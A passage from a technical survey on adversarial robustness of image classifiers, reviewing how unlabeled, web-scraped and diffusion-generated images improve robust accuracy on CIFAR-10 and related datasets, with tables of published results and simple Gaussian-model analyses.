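| Zhai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 / 45,000 | 30.5% | 33.5% | 50.0% |
| Zhai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 / 40,000 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% |

In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, unlabeled images gave 94% of the improvement that labeled ones would have given on CIFAR-10, and 91% on SVHN. Their paper reports more than 95%, apparently because they divided one accuracy by the other instead of comparing the improvements. The shortfall grew with fewer labels, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 51.9% with 2,000 labels to 47.7% with 1,000. Shorter runs with ℓ2 budgets gave similar results.

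The absolute figures are probably too high. Uesato and colleagues used a 20-step attack for these comparisons, and when they tested their best network from a later experiment with a stronger attack, its robust accuracy fell from 63.7% to 56.3%. The perturbation budgets also differ, with 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.01 and 4/255 in the two SVHN experiments. Comparisons within a row are more reliable because all the figures in a row come from the same attack.

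SVHN's extra images are easier than its core training set, so the SVHN experiment of Carmon and colleagues isn't quite a same-distribution test. Their 75.3% baseline may also reflect some robust overfitting, because they trained every network for 98,000 steps, or about 170 passes through the core set but only 21 through the full one. Neither problem affects the comparison between 86.0% and 86.4%, where the images are identical and only the labels differ.

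Zhai and colleagues gained much less from unlabeled data, and the decomposition helps to explain why. With 10,000 labels, their method raised the share of correctly classified test images that the network still classified correctly under attack from 50.8% to 57.9%, close to the 58.5% of the network trained on 50,000 labels. But standard accuracy stayed at about 73%, compared with 85% for the fully labelled network, and this gap accounts for nearly all of the remaining difference in robust accuracy.

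Their method takes its pseudo-labels from the robust network at every training step, so it never benefits from a more accurate, normally trained classifier. It also gave the unlabeled images little weight, because larger weights made it hard for training to converge. These choices probably explain much of the difference from Uesato and colleagues' results, though the networks and attacks differed too. The attack used in training also had to be strong. With a single attack step, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.1% with 5,000 labels and 2.3% with 10,000.

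### Wrong pseudo-labels in neural networks

Uesato and colleagues also tested how much the first classifier's accuracy matters. They trained versions of it on 500 to 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. They then used each version to pseudo-label 16,000 other images, and trained a robust network on those and 4,000 correctly labelled ones. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48%, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than for a network trained on the 4,000 labelled images alone.

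Pseudo-label errors hurt ordinary training more. When Uesato and colleagues trained networks normally on the same pseudo-labels, standard accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each additional point of pseudo-label error. They conclude that the unlabeled images mainly teach the network to be stable, and that an image can do this as well with the wrong label as with the right one.

The experiment is less extreme than it sounds, because a classifier that is wrong 48% of the time is still far better than random guessing, which would be wrong 90% of the time with ten classes. The robust network also had 4,000 correct labels in every run, so the result does not show what happens with only 500 labels in total. Random mistakes did less damage than a real classifier's. When random flips made about 50% of the labels wrong, the improvement was still 8.0 points. In the Gaussian model, a classifier's mistakes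 all lean in the direction of its own weights, while random ones cancel out, which may explain the difference.

None of this helps when inputs are scarce as well as labels. If the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images are the only data, self-training has no images to pseudo-label, and robust accuracy stays at 32.5%.

### Choosing which unlabeled images to use

Adversarial training is slow, and a large pool of extra images makes it slower. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) asked whether a small part of the pool would be enough. They reason that a network learns little from an image far from the decision boundary, because no perturbation within the budget can move the image across it. Their simplest method selects the images on which a classifier is least confident. Their most successful method applies k-means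 clustering to the network's internal representations of the images and uses the clusters to find the most uncertain region. It then mixes images from that region with others to avoid overfitting to the boundary.

Ghosh and colleagues report that training on a selected fifth to a tenth of the extra images gives nearly the same robust accuracy as training on the full pool to convergence, in a third to a quarter of the total running time. On SVHN, a selected tenth of the generated images did about as well as all of them. The extra images came from other sources or from generative models, so the results do not show how much selection would save when the unlabeled data match the labeled data exactly.

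The finding conflicts with the simple Gaussian account, in which pseudo-labels for inputs near the first classifier's boundary are barely more accurate than chance, so these inputs add noise to the average and almost no signal. However, a network under adversarial training does not average its inputs. Once it fits the easy images securely, most of the remaining loss comes from images near the boundary. But Lee and colleagues found that removing the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10's labelled training images raised robust accuracy, and hard images often lie near the boundary. Both results are possible if a moderate number of boundary images helps and a large number hurts, which would also explain why the best selection method keeps a mixture.

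## Unlabeled images from a different source

In the experiments with hidden CIFAR-10 and SVHN labels, the unlabeled images came from the same dataset as the labeled ones. Getting more images than the dataset contains usually means scraping them from the web, then using one model to discard irrelevant images and another to assign pseudo-labels. Each step moves the extra data away from the original distribution. A search engine returns different photographs from those in the dataset, a filter that keeps only confident predictions tends to keep typical examples, and some pseudo-labels are wrong.

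### Half a million Tiny Images

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection whose creators sent keywords to image search engines and shrank the results to 32 × 32 pixels. Most of the collection shows none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the keywords are unreliable labels. For *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 images from it as follows:

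1. Train a wide residual network on eleven classes, the ten in CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. A million random Tiny Images whose keywords do not occur in CIFAR-10 serve as examples of "everything else".
2. Discard any image within a Euclidean distance of 2000/255 (about 7.8) of a CIFAR-10 test image, so that no near-copy of a test image gets into the training set. This leaves 65.8 million of the 79.3 million images.
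3. For each of the ten classes, keep the 50,000 images that the network assigns to it most confidently.

Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90–95% of the images the filter selects are relevant, but many of those it selects as frogs or deer show something else. They also used CIFAR-10 test images to decide which version of the filter to keep. This leaks a little information from the test set, which probably matters little because the filter only chooses the extra images.

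A normally trained network with 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 then assigned the pseudo-labels. Each batch used to train the robust network was half CIFAR-10 images and half extra images. Training therefore made about 100 passes through CIFAR-10 and ten through the extra images.

The table gives the 2019 results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attack is 40-step PGD with five restarts, which Carmon and colleagues tuned to reduce their self-trained network's accuracy as much as possible.

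| Training | Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, published network | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, their own run with early stopping | none | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, no attack in training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

The extra images raised robust accuracy by 7.1 points over the published network, which was slightly larger, and by 8.4 points over the run with the same architecture. Part of this gain comes from preventing robust overfitting. When Carmon and colleagues kept their training settings but removed the extra images, robust accuracy fell towards the end of training and finished at 50.8%. They saw no such decline with the extra images.

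In ordinary training, the same images raised standard accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 96.0% to 96.4%. This would be expected if robustness needs more data than accuracy, but it could also be because standard accuracy had little room to rise, or because a network trained on another network's pseudo-labels mostly learns to copy it. Xing, Song and Cheng, in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), proved an extreme version of this copying for linear and logistic regression. Without an adversary, a model trained on unlimited pseudo-labelled inputs converges to the model that labelled them, including its errors.

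Xing and colleagues also quote 53.08% for CIFAR-10 without the extra images and 59.53% with them, at the same budget. These are probably AutoAttack results, since they are two to three points below the PGD figures. If so, the extra images still add about 6.5 points under AutoAttack, which is most of the gain measured with PGD. By April 2026, the leader on RobustBench was about 14 points above the 59.53% result.

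In a separate experiment, Carmon and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. This gives a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations, so the results did not depend on any attack. The extra images raised the guaranteed accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%.

Researchers can no longer repeat the whole experiment from the original source, Tiny Images. Its creators withdrew the collection in June 2020 and asked researchers to delete their copies, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported slurs among its keywords. Carmon and colleagues released their data with their code, so a researcher who has the selected images could still rerun the robust training, though this would go against the creators' request. Testing a different filter or selecting a larger set would require the full collection.

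### Irrelevant images

Carmon and colleagues also replaced part of their selection with random Tiny Images, keeping the total at 500,000. They used a smaller network for this, which had 52.1% robust accuracy without any added images. The benefit grew with the share of relevant images and was noticeable at 50% and close to its maximum at 80%. With random images alone, adversarial training gained almost nothing but did not get worse. Randomized smoothing was more sensitive to irrelevant images, and its guaranteed accuracy dropped below the baseline when 20% or fewer of the images were relevant.

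In the Gaussian model, suppose a share $\alpha$ of the unlabeled inputs comes from the two classes and the rest is pure noise centred on the origin. The noise inputs act like wrong pseudo-labels, multiplying the signal in the average by $\alpha$ but leaving the noise unchanged. The learner therefore needs $1/\alpha^2$ times as many inputs in total as it would if all were relevant, or $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant ones. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training cannot avoid this increase.

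In the earlier example, one label and about 850 unlabeled inputs were enough for 1% robust error. The learner would need about 3,400 unlabeled inputs if only half were relevant, and about 21,000 if only a fifth were. Any fixed share of relevant inputs is therefore enough in principle, but filtering out the irrelevant ones can greatly reduce the number needed.

The image results are roughly consistent with the $1/\alpha^2$ rule, which implies that 500,000 images, half of them relevant, are about as useful as 125,000 relevant ones. When Carmon and colleagues varied the number of selected images, 100,000 gave about half the benefit of 500,000, so a half-relevant set of 500,000 should still help noticeably. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different networks.

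It is hard to say how much using more than 500,000 extra images would help. Returns were already diminishing, but Carmon and colleagues had not tuned training separately for each amount of data. With 40,000 extra images, the network did worse than the baseline, which they attribute to unsuitable training settings. A larger selection would also have been less relevant, because Tiny Images had few relevant images left.

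With 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels for training the pseudo-labeller, robust accuracy was about as high as the best fully supervised result, and with 2,000 it was 2 points lower. But the filter still used all 50,000 labels, so these counts understate how many labels the whole procedure needs.

### Classes that differ in another direction

Noise inputs dilute the signal, but a shifted source can do more damage, because its own classes may differ in a way that is useless for the original task. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, studied this possibility in a generalized Gaussian model. The labelled classes have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and the unlabeled inputs form two clusters with means $\tilde\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu_2$. The learner uses self-training and places a linear boundary halfway between the averages of the two pseudo-labelled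 groups. The shift is

$$d_\nu=\frac{\max\big(\|\tilde\mu_1-\mu_1\|_2,\ \|\tilde\mu_2-\mu_2\|_2\big)}{\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|_2},$$

the larger distance that a class centre has moved, relative to the distance between the new centres.

If $d_\nu$ is below a certain constant (at most ¼), a fixed number of labels and on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d\,\log d$ shifted inputs are enough for at most 1% robust error in high dimensions. Up to logarithmic factors, the task needs this many inputs even without a shift. The theorem also requires the two clusters to be far apart and neither to be too rare. For classes centred at $\pm\mu$ and clusters at $\pm\tilde\mu$, a shift below ¼ means the angle between $\mu$ and $\tilde\mu$ is less than 30 degrees.

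A two-dimensional example shows how a shift can help or hurt. The labelled classes have centres $\pm(3,0)$, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.5. Only the first coordinate is useful, and the best possible robust error is 0.6%. From a few labels, the learner has found the weights $(1,1)$, which are 45 degrees from the best direction. It then trains on unlimited pseudo-labelled inputs from one of two sources.

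| Training data | Shift $d_\nu$ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | – | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| Unlabeled clusters at ±(3, 1) | 0.16 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Unlabeled clusters at ±(0, 3) | 0.71 | 48% | 67% |

The clusters at $\pm(3,1)$ differ mainly in the first coordinate, so self-training turns the weights towards the useful direction. The clusters at $\pm(0,3)$ differ only in the second coordinate, and self-training replaces a fairly good classifier with a useless one. The initial classifier puts 99.8% of inputs from the first pair and 98.3% from the second on the expected side, so confident pseudo-labels do not show that a source is suitable.

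Deng and colleagues proved that when $d_\nu$ is ½ or more, robust error can be at least 49%. This result describes the worst source in that range, and other sources with equally large shifts can help. In their example of a helpful shift, the means are $\mu=(2\varepsilon,\dots,2\varepsilon)$ and $\tilde\mu=(\varepsilon,\dots,\varepsilon)$, so $d_\nu$ is exactly ½, and they prove that robust error is no higher with the shifted data than with unshifted data. But the two means point the same way, so with plenty of data both sources lead to nearly the same classifier.

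When the mean's coordinates are unequal, unlabeled data from a different source can lower robust error more than data from the same source. In the earlier example of a mean with one coordinate of 3 and a hundred of 0.4, using the mean as the weights gave 24% robust error, and self-training on more data from the same source does not lower it. If the unlabeled classes differ only in the large coordinate, the robust error falls to 0.7%, even though $d_\nu$ is 0.67. The effect of a shift depends on whether it removes signal that the adversary could have exploited or signal that the classifier needs.

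A source can also help when its classes differ in another direction than the original classes do, as long as they differ in the same coordinates. Deng and colleagues use the unlabeled data to find those coordinates, discard the rest, and then fit the classifier to the labeled data alone. If only $m$ of the $d$ coordinates matter, the number of labels needed grows like $\sqrt m\,\log d$ instead of roughly $\sqrt d$.

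For their image experiments, they searched Bing for keywords related to CIFAR-10's classes and collected 500,000 images within hours, with no expert curation. A network trained on CIFAR-10 agreed with the resulting labels only 68% of the time. Adding the images to the training data without their labels still gave 58.8% robust accuracy against 40-step PGD, 3.4 points above the published TRADES network. That is about half the improvement from the filtered Tiny Images, with the same architecture and a similar attack. On SVHN, they added random noise to the extra images to make them less similar to the originals. The improvement shrank as the noise increased, but robust accuracy stayed above the baseline.

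### How much weight to give a biased source

The learner in these theorems trains only on the pseudo-labelled inputs, whereas in practice people mix them with the labelled data. Xing and colleagues analysed the mixture for linear and logistic regression under an ℓ2 attack. Apart from pseudo-label errors, the extra inputs reduce the part of the weights' squared error that comes from having a finite sample. If their distribution is wrong, they also add error through a bias that more of the same data cannot remove.

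Suppose the labelled data alone give a squared error of 1, the squared bias of the new source is 2, and inputs from both sources are equally noisy. Adding one extra input for every three labelled examples lowers the error to 0.88. Adding one for every labelled example brings it back to 1, and with unlimited extra inputs it rises to 2. The learner can avoid this by limiting the total weight of the new source. If the extra inputs always carry a third of the weight, the error falls to 0.67 as their number grows. Xing and colleagues conclude that more extra data is always better if it is weighted correctly, and they propose an algorithm that adjusts the weight during training.

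Carmon and colleagues filled only half of each batch with extra images, which put a similar limit on those images' influence. This may help explain why completely irrelevant images did no harm in their adversarial training.

### Pretraining on another labelled dataset

Outside images can also help even if they belong to none of the task's classes. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika adversarially trained a network on ImageNet and then adapted it to CIFAR-10 with further adversarial training. The outside images need labels, but the labels can be for a different set of classes. These images influence the final network only through its starting weights, whereas self-training uses outside images as extra examples of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

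Carmon and colleagues list the pretrained network at 87.1% standard accuracy and 57.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.8% robust accuracy for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone. An attack with 1,000 restarts lowered the pretrained network's robust accuracy to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set.

Much of the improvement over 45.8% may come from avoiding robust overfitting. Under the attack from the TRADES paper, the pretrained network scored 58.2%, while Rice and colleagues later reached 57.7% with early stopping and no outside data. Robust self-training scored 63.1% under that attack, so its advantage is harder to attribute to avoiding overfitting.

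## Why generated images help when they carry no new information

By 2023, adding generated images to adversarial training had given higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than adding real images from elsewhere. The generated images came from generative models, which produce new images resembling their training data. These models had trained only on CIFAR-10, so they had no outside source of information, whereas a photograph from the web can show something that no CIFAR-10 image shows.

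Information theory makes the puzzle exact. Let $D$ be the unknown true distribution, $S$ the training set and $G$ the generated images. The generator computes $G$ from $S$ and some random numbers, so given $S$, the images in $G$ are independent of $D$. Therefore

$$I(D;\,S,G)=I(D;\,S),$$

where $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which no processing of data can add information about where the data came from. Fitting a generator, sampling from it and training on the samples is just another learning algorithm applied to $S$. The lower bound that Schmidt and colleagues proved covers every algorithm, so generated inputs cannot get around it.

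### Sampling from a fitted Gaussian

In the Gaussian model, the sample-mean classifier uses the average of the vectors $y_ix_i$ as its weights. Call this average $\hat\theta$. A generator fitted to the same examples draws a random label $\tilde y$ and outputs $\tilde x=\tilde y\hat\theta+\sigma g$. Averaging $m$ of the products $\tilde y\tilde x$ gives

$$\hat\theta+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\,g',$$

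where $g'$ is fresh standard normal noise. This is the old classifier with slightly noisier weights. In the worked example with $d=10^8$, 760 labelled examples gave a robust error of about 50%. Retraining on a million generated inputs raises it by 0.8 points.

A generator with a useful assumption built in does much better. The mean in that example has equal coordinates, and a learner that uses this fact needs only one labelled example. A learner that doesn't use it can still benefit from it through the generator's samples. If equal coordinates are built into the generator, one labelled example is enough to estimate their common value to within about 0.006, and the sample-mean classifier trained on a million generated samples has practically no robust error. The whole gain comes from the assumption, and a false one could have done as much harm.

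A milder assumption can also help a learner that uses its data badly. In the earlier example with one signal coordinate, $5y$, and 10,000 coordinates of noise, the noise separated the 100 training examples by accident, which left the adversarially trained maximum-margin classifier with 34% robust error. Compare two Gaussian generators fitted to those 100 examples:

- One estimates the mean and variance of each coordinate times the label, and draws the coordinates independently. In its samples, the noise no longer separates the classes so widely, while the first coordinate always agrees with the label. Training on a million samples lowers the robust error to about 28%, and it would approach zero, very slowly, with more.
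- The other also fits every correlation between coordinates. All 100 examples have the same margin under the maximum-margin classifier, so the fitted Gaussian has no spread in that direction, and every sample has that margin too. Training on the samples returns the same classifier, with 34% robust error.

Independence holds in these data, but the classifier uses it only if the generator supplies it. The gains on images must come from a similar source, either the way networks use their training set or the assumptions about images built into the generator.

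### From 50,000 images to a million

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, adapted robust self-training to generated images:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Draw 100,000 images per class from the generative model, with the classifier's predictions as pseudo-labels. The classifier had 95.7% standard accuracy.
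3. Run adversarial training on batches that mix real and generated images in a fixed proportion.

The main generator was a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), a network that learns to remove noise from images and generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a wide residual network from 54.4% to 60.7%. Using only generated images in the final stage gave 58.4%.

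Gowal and colleagues compared five generators. The table gives each generator's Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard image classifier computes for generated and real images. A lower FID means a closer match. For the next column, they pooled 10,000 training, 10,000 test and 10,000 generated images and found each generated image's nearest neighbour. If the generated images were like the real ones, a third of them would have another generated image as their nearest neighbour.

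| Generator | FID | Nearest neighbour is also generated | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.4% |
| One Gaussian per class | 117.6 | 99.7% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE (variational autoencoder) | 26.4 | 75.9% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN (adversarial network) | 13.8 | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 (adversarial network) | 2.6 | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 3.2 | 41.5% | 60.7% |

(Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, learn by trying to fool a second network that separates their images from real ones.)

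The Gaussian images are coloured blurs, so any improvement from them is surprising. The gain is small, at 0.9 points for the best of several mixing proportions, and ten runs without generated images had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The gain is more believable because every proportion between 50% and 90% real images helped.

The best proportion of real to generated images depends on the generator. For the Gaussian blurs it was 80% real, and anything below 50% real reduced robust accuracy. With good diffusion models, the generated share should be larger. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used 30% real images when they had a million generated ones, and 20% when they had more. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) also found 30% real to be best, in a preliminary test of networks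 with mathematically guaranteed robustness.

### How far the generated images are from real ones

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, asked when robustness on generated images carries over to real ones. They measure a classifier's average robustness, $\mathrm{Rob}$, as the mean distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier mislabels. For a real distribution $D$ and a generated one $\tilde D$ with the same class proportions, they proved that every classifier $f$ satisfies

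$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(f,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(f,D)\big|\;\le\;W(D,\tilde D).$$

Here $W$ is the conditional Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance achievable by pairing real images with generated images of the same class. If a mislabelled point lies at distance $r$ from one image in a pair, its distance from the other is at most $r$ plus the distance between the two images. Averaging over the pairs proves the bound.

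A classifier trained only on generated images can therefore lose robustness in two ways. It may do worse on new generated images than on those in its training set, and it may lose up to $W$ more on real images. Drawing more samples shrinks the first loss but not the second. In the Gaussian test, $W$ for an ℓ2 budget is the distance between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta$. This is the learner's original estimation error, so generating data only moves it from the first loss to the second. Generated images can help if the generator's error is smaller than the error adversarial training would make without them.

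The bound limits an average distance, not robust accuracy at a given budget, and nobody can compute $W$ reliably from samples in 3,072 dimensions. Sehwag and colleagues therefore train a network to tell real images from generated ones while an adversary perturbs both. If $A(\varepsilon)$ is the best possible accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$, their measure is

$$\mathrm{ARC}=\int_0^\infty\big(A(\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\big)\,d\varepsilon.$$

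Even a four-layer network could tell every generator's images from real ones almost perfectly when there was no adversary. Under adversarial attack, accuracy on DDPM images fell to near chance at very small perturbation budgets, so their ARC is small.

They then trained a ResNet-18 on a million images from each of seven generators, with no real images, and tested it on CIFAR-10. DDPM images gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 48.7% for the 50,000 real images. The six GANs gave between 32.4% and 45.0%. ARC correctly ranked all seven generators in order of robust accuracy, which would happen by chance once in 5,040 tries. FID put StyleGAN ahead of DDPM and got most of the other positions wrong.

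ARC is a good predictor here, but the theory behind it is weaker than the ranking suggests. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the distance between two distributions, $W\ge4\,\mathrm{ARC}$, so a small ARC does not prove that they are close. Using ARC to select individual images added only 0.5 points in one setting and 0.2 in another.

FID has a different weakness, because researchers usually compute it against the training images. A generator that copied those images would get a perfect score and contribute nothing. BigGAN's images lack variety, which hurts robustness on real images. When Gowal and colleagues trained on BigGAN images alone, robust accuracy was 52 points higher on new BigGAN images than on CIFAR-10 test images. For DDPM, the difference was 6 points.

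### What a generator can know about images

Xing and colleagues explain why such knowledge would matter more for robust training than for ordinary training. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the best ordinary weights are the true weights $\theta_0$, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Under an ℓ2 attack, the best weights are

$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\lambda\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0,$$

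where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs and $\lambda$ grows with the budget. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 4 and 0.25. The robust solution keeps 89% of the first weight but only 33% of the second. A robust learner therefore has to know how the inputs vary as well as how they determine the label.

A generator can supply this knowledge if it estimates $\Sigma$ better than adversarial training does implicitly. Xing and colleagues give an example in which the correlation between two coordinates fades as they get further apart. An estimator that exploits this has a squared error of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means faster fading, while the plain sample covariance has an error of order $d/n$. With $d=3072$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\beta=1$, these errors are 0.0007 and 0.06, up to constants. The improvement comes from assuming that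 distant coordinates are nearly unrelated, not from more data. Photographs have a similar structure, since neighbouring pixels are usually more alike than distant ones, and diffusion networks are probably good at exploiting it. However, the theory covers only linear models, so it shows that this mechanism is possible but not that it operates in image networks.

Gowal and colleagues give two conditions under which generated data leads to the best robust classifier that the network can represent. The classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels must be right on every realistic image, and the generated distribution must equal the true one. If the network has unlimited capacity, the two distributions don't have to be equal, as long as the generator has some chance of producing an image in every region of realistic images and never produces one that is adversarial to the labelling classifier.

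They use the relaxed version to explain why Gaussian blurs help, but it does not fit their own sampler. That sampler compresses each class to 200 dimensions before fitting the Gaussian, so it cannot reach most of the 3,072-dimensional space. The conditions also assume a labelling classifier that is correct everywhere. That is close to true on CIFAR-10, where 50,000 images are enough for about 95% standard accuracy. Generated images can then serve the same purpose as unlabeled photographs, which is mainly to train the network to be stable, and again the pseudo-labels need not be very accurate. With a labelling classifier of only 74.5% accuracy, the robust network still reached 58.2%.

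### Fewer repeats and harder images

Generated data also reduce how often the network trains on the same image, which should make memorization harder. Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images but fixed training at 400 epochs of 50,000 images. With 30% real images in every batch, the network trains on each real image 120 times instead of 400, and the other 14 million training samples come from the generated set. The second column of the table divides 14 million by the number of generated images to give the average number of times each one is used.

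| Generated images | Average uses of each | Robust accuracy: best / final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% / 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.7% / 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.9% / 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.9% / 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.8% / 62.8% |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.4% / 63.5% |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 64.2% / 64.3% |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.5% / 64.5% |

Robust overfitting disappeared at around 500,000 generated images. Without generated images, robust accuracy at the end of training was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. This gap closed as the generated set grew, because training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose.

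Using more than a million images can still be useful, although the gains are small after 400 epochs. In that time the network cannot use all of the 20 or 50 million images even once. When Wang and colleagues trained on 20 million images for 2,400 epochs, robust accuracy rose from 63.8% to 67.3%. Longer training without generated images made the network worse.

The extra images also have to resemble real ones, because less repetition cannot explain the whole benefit. A million BigGAN images would reduce repetition about as much as a million DDPM images, but they added 1.6 points, while the DDPM images added 6.3.

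Generated images may also help by filling in the region near the decision boundary. Ghosh and colleagues, whose selection methods favour such images, fine-tuned a DDPM to produce them directly. They report that this reduced the extra data needed by a similar amount to selection. This is fair evidence that images near the boundary provide much of the benefit of a generated set.

It is less clear whether ordinary diffusion samples include especially many hard images. Wang and colleagues infer that they do from the falling training accuracy, but training accuracy would fall with any larger set that the network sees fewer times. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, cite contrary evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. Both could be true, because a million images that are easier on average can still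 include far more hard ones than a training set of 50,000.

### Better diffusion models

Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM ("elucidating diffusion model"), trained on the same 50,000 images. They specified the class of each image it generated, so the images needed no pseudo-labels. The table shows results for a large wide residual network under AutoAttack or a similarly strong attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

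| Generated images | Epochs | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 200 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 100 million, DDPM (2021) | 2,000 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 1 million, EDM (2023) | 400 | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| 5 million, EDM (2023) | 800 | 92.6% | 67.9% |
| 50 million, EDM (2023) | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The fairest comparison of the two generators is between their 2,000-epoch runs, which also used the same batch size. EDM gave 4.6 points more robust accuracy with half as many images. In the EDM rows, the number of images and the length of training increase together, so the table does not show their separate effects.

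All of these networks started from the same 50,000 photographs, so the 57% reached in 2020 was not the limit of what those photographs can support. At least 13 points of the shortfall came from the training method. Some of the improvement may come from years of tuning generators and training settings on CIFAR-10, which adds outside knowledge, but tuning is unlikely to explain most of it.

Image quality matters up to a point. Wang and colleagues varied it by changing the number of denoising steps, using a million images and a smaller network. Five steps gave a poor FID of 35.5 and 57.8% robust accuracy. Ten steps gave 2.5 and 62.8%, and twenty gave 1.8 and 63.4%. Class labels also matter. Without them, twenty steps gave an FID of 2.0 and 62.5% robust accuracy, slightly less than ten steps with labels, despite the better FID.

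Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated data help, and suggest also using the generator's internal features to train the classifier. As a diffusion model removes noise from an image, its inner layers compute features that describe the image's content. Their method adds a term to the adversarial training loss that is lower when the classifier's features for an attacked image, after a small learned transformation, point in the same direction as the diffusion model's features for the original. The diffusion model stays fixed, and the finished classifier does not need it.

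| Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy without / with diffusion features |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 (wide residual network) | none | 55.3% / 57.7% |
| WRN-28-10 (wide residual network) | 1 million | 63.4% / 64.1% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.3% / 67.9% |
| ViT-B/2 (vision transformer) | 50 million | 71.3% / 72.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion features come from the same EDM model that produced the images, so they too carry no new information. They help most when there are no generated images, which suggests that the two methods partly extract the same knowledge. But the methods don't seem to be interchangeable. Huang and colleagues counted how many directions in its feature space a network needs to keep 99% of its standard accuracy. Generated images lowered the number from 14 to 11, while diffusion features raised it to 42.

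A control experiment indicates that learning to generate images matters. Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them, and used its features as the target. With a million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 63.4% without a feature target.

Their best result is still below the 73.7% achieved by the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench as of April 2026. That network also trained on images from a diffusion model, but it used far more computation.

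### Generators trained on outside images

Generated images can carry new information when the generator was trained on data beyond the target dataset, so it isn't puzzling that they help in that case. Wang and colleagues compared this kind of generator with one trained only on the target dataset, using Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes taken from ImageNet. In both cases they trained the same network for 400 epochs with a million generated images.

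| Generator's training data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No generator | 51.6% | 21.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet only | 53.6% | 23.4% |
| All of ImageNet | 65.2% | 31.3% |

The generator trained on Tiny ImageNet alone added 1.8 points of robust accuracy, and the one trained on ImageNet added 9.7. ImageNet has many more photographs of the same 200 classes, so most of the larger gain probably comes from those photographs and should be counted as a gain from outside data. Those photographs may also include some of Tiny ImageNet's test images. Gowal and colleagues also used an ImageNet generator for Tiny ImageNet, so their 5-point improvement on that dataset is not evidence that generated images help without new information.

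On ImageNet, where a generator can learn from over a million photographs but must model a harder distribution, the effect has varied. Gowal and colleagues found a gain of 0.9 points for a ResNet-152 and almost none for the smaller ResNet-50, at a budget of 4/255. Huang and colleagues added 4 million generated images and gained 4.9 points with one architecture and 3.3 with another. Their networks started from weights pretrained on a large outside collection, so the final accuracies of 54.3% and 54.9% don't come from ImageNet alone. The gains are easier to interpret because the networks trained without generated images started from the same weights.

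## Data augmentation and weight averaging

A cheaper way to get new training images from old ones is data augmentation, which transforms existing images on the assumption that the label stays correct. A mirrored photograph of a truck is still a photograph of a truck. Like a generator trained on the same images, augmentation adds no information about the true distribution beyond this assumption. These are the transformations that researchers have mainly tried in adversarial training:

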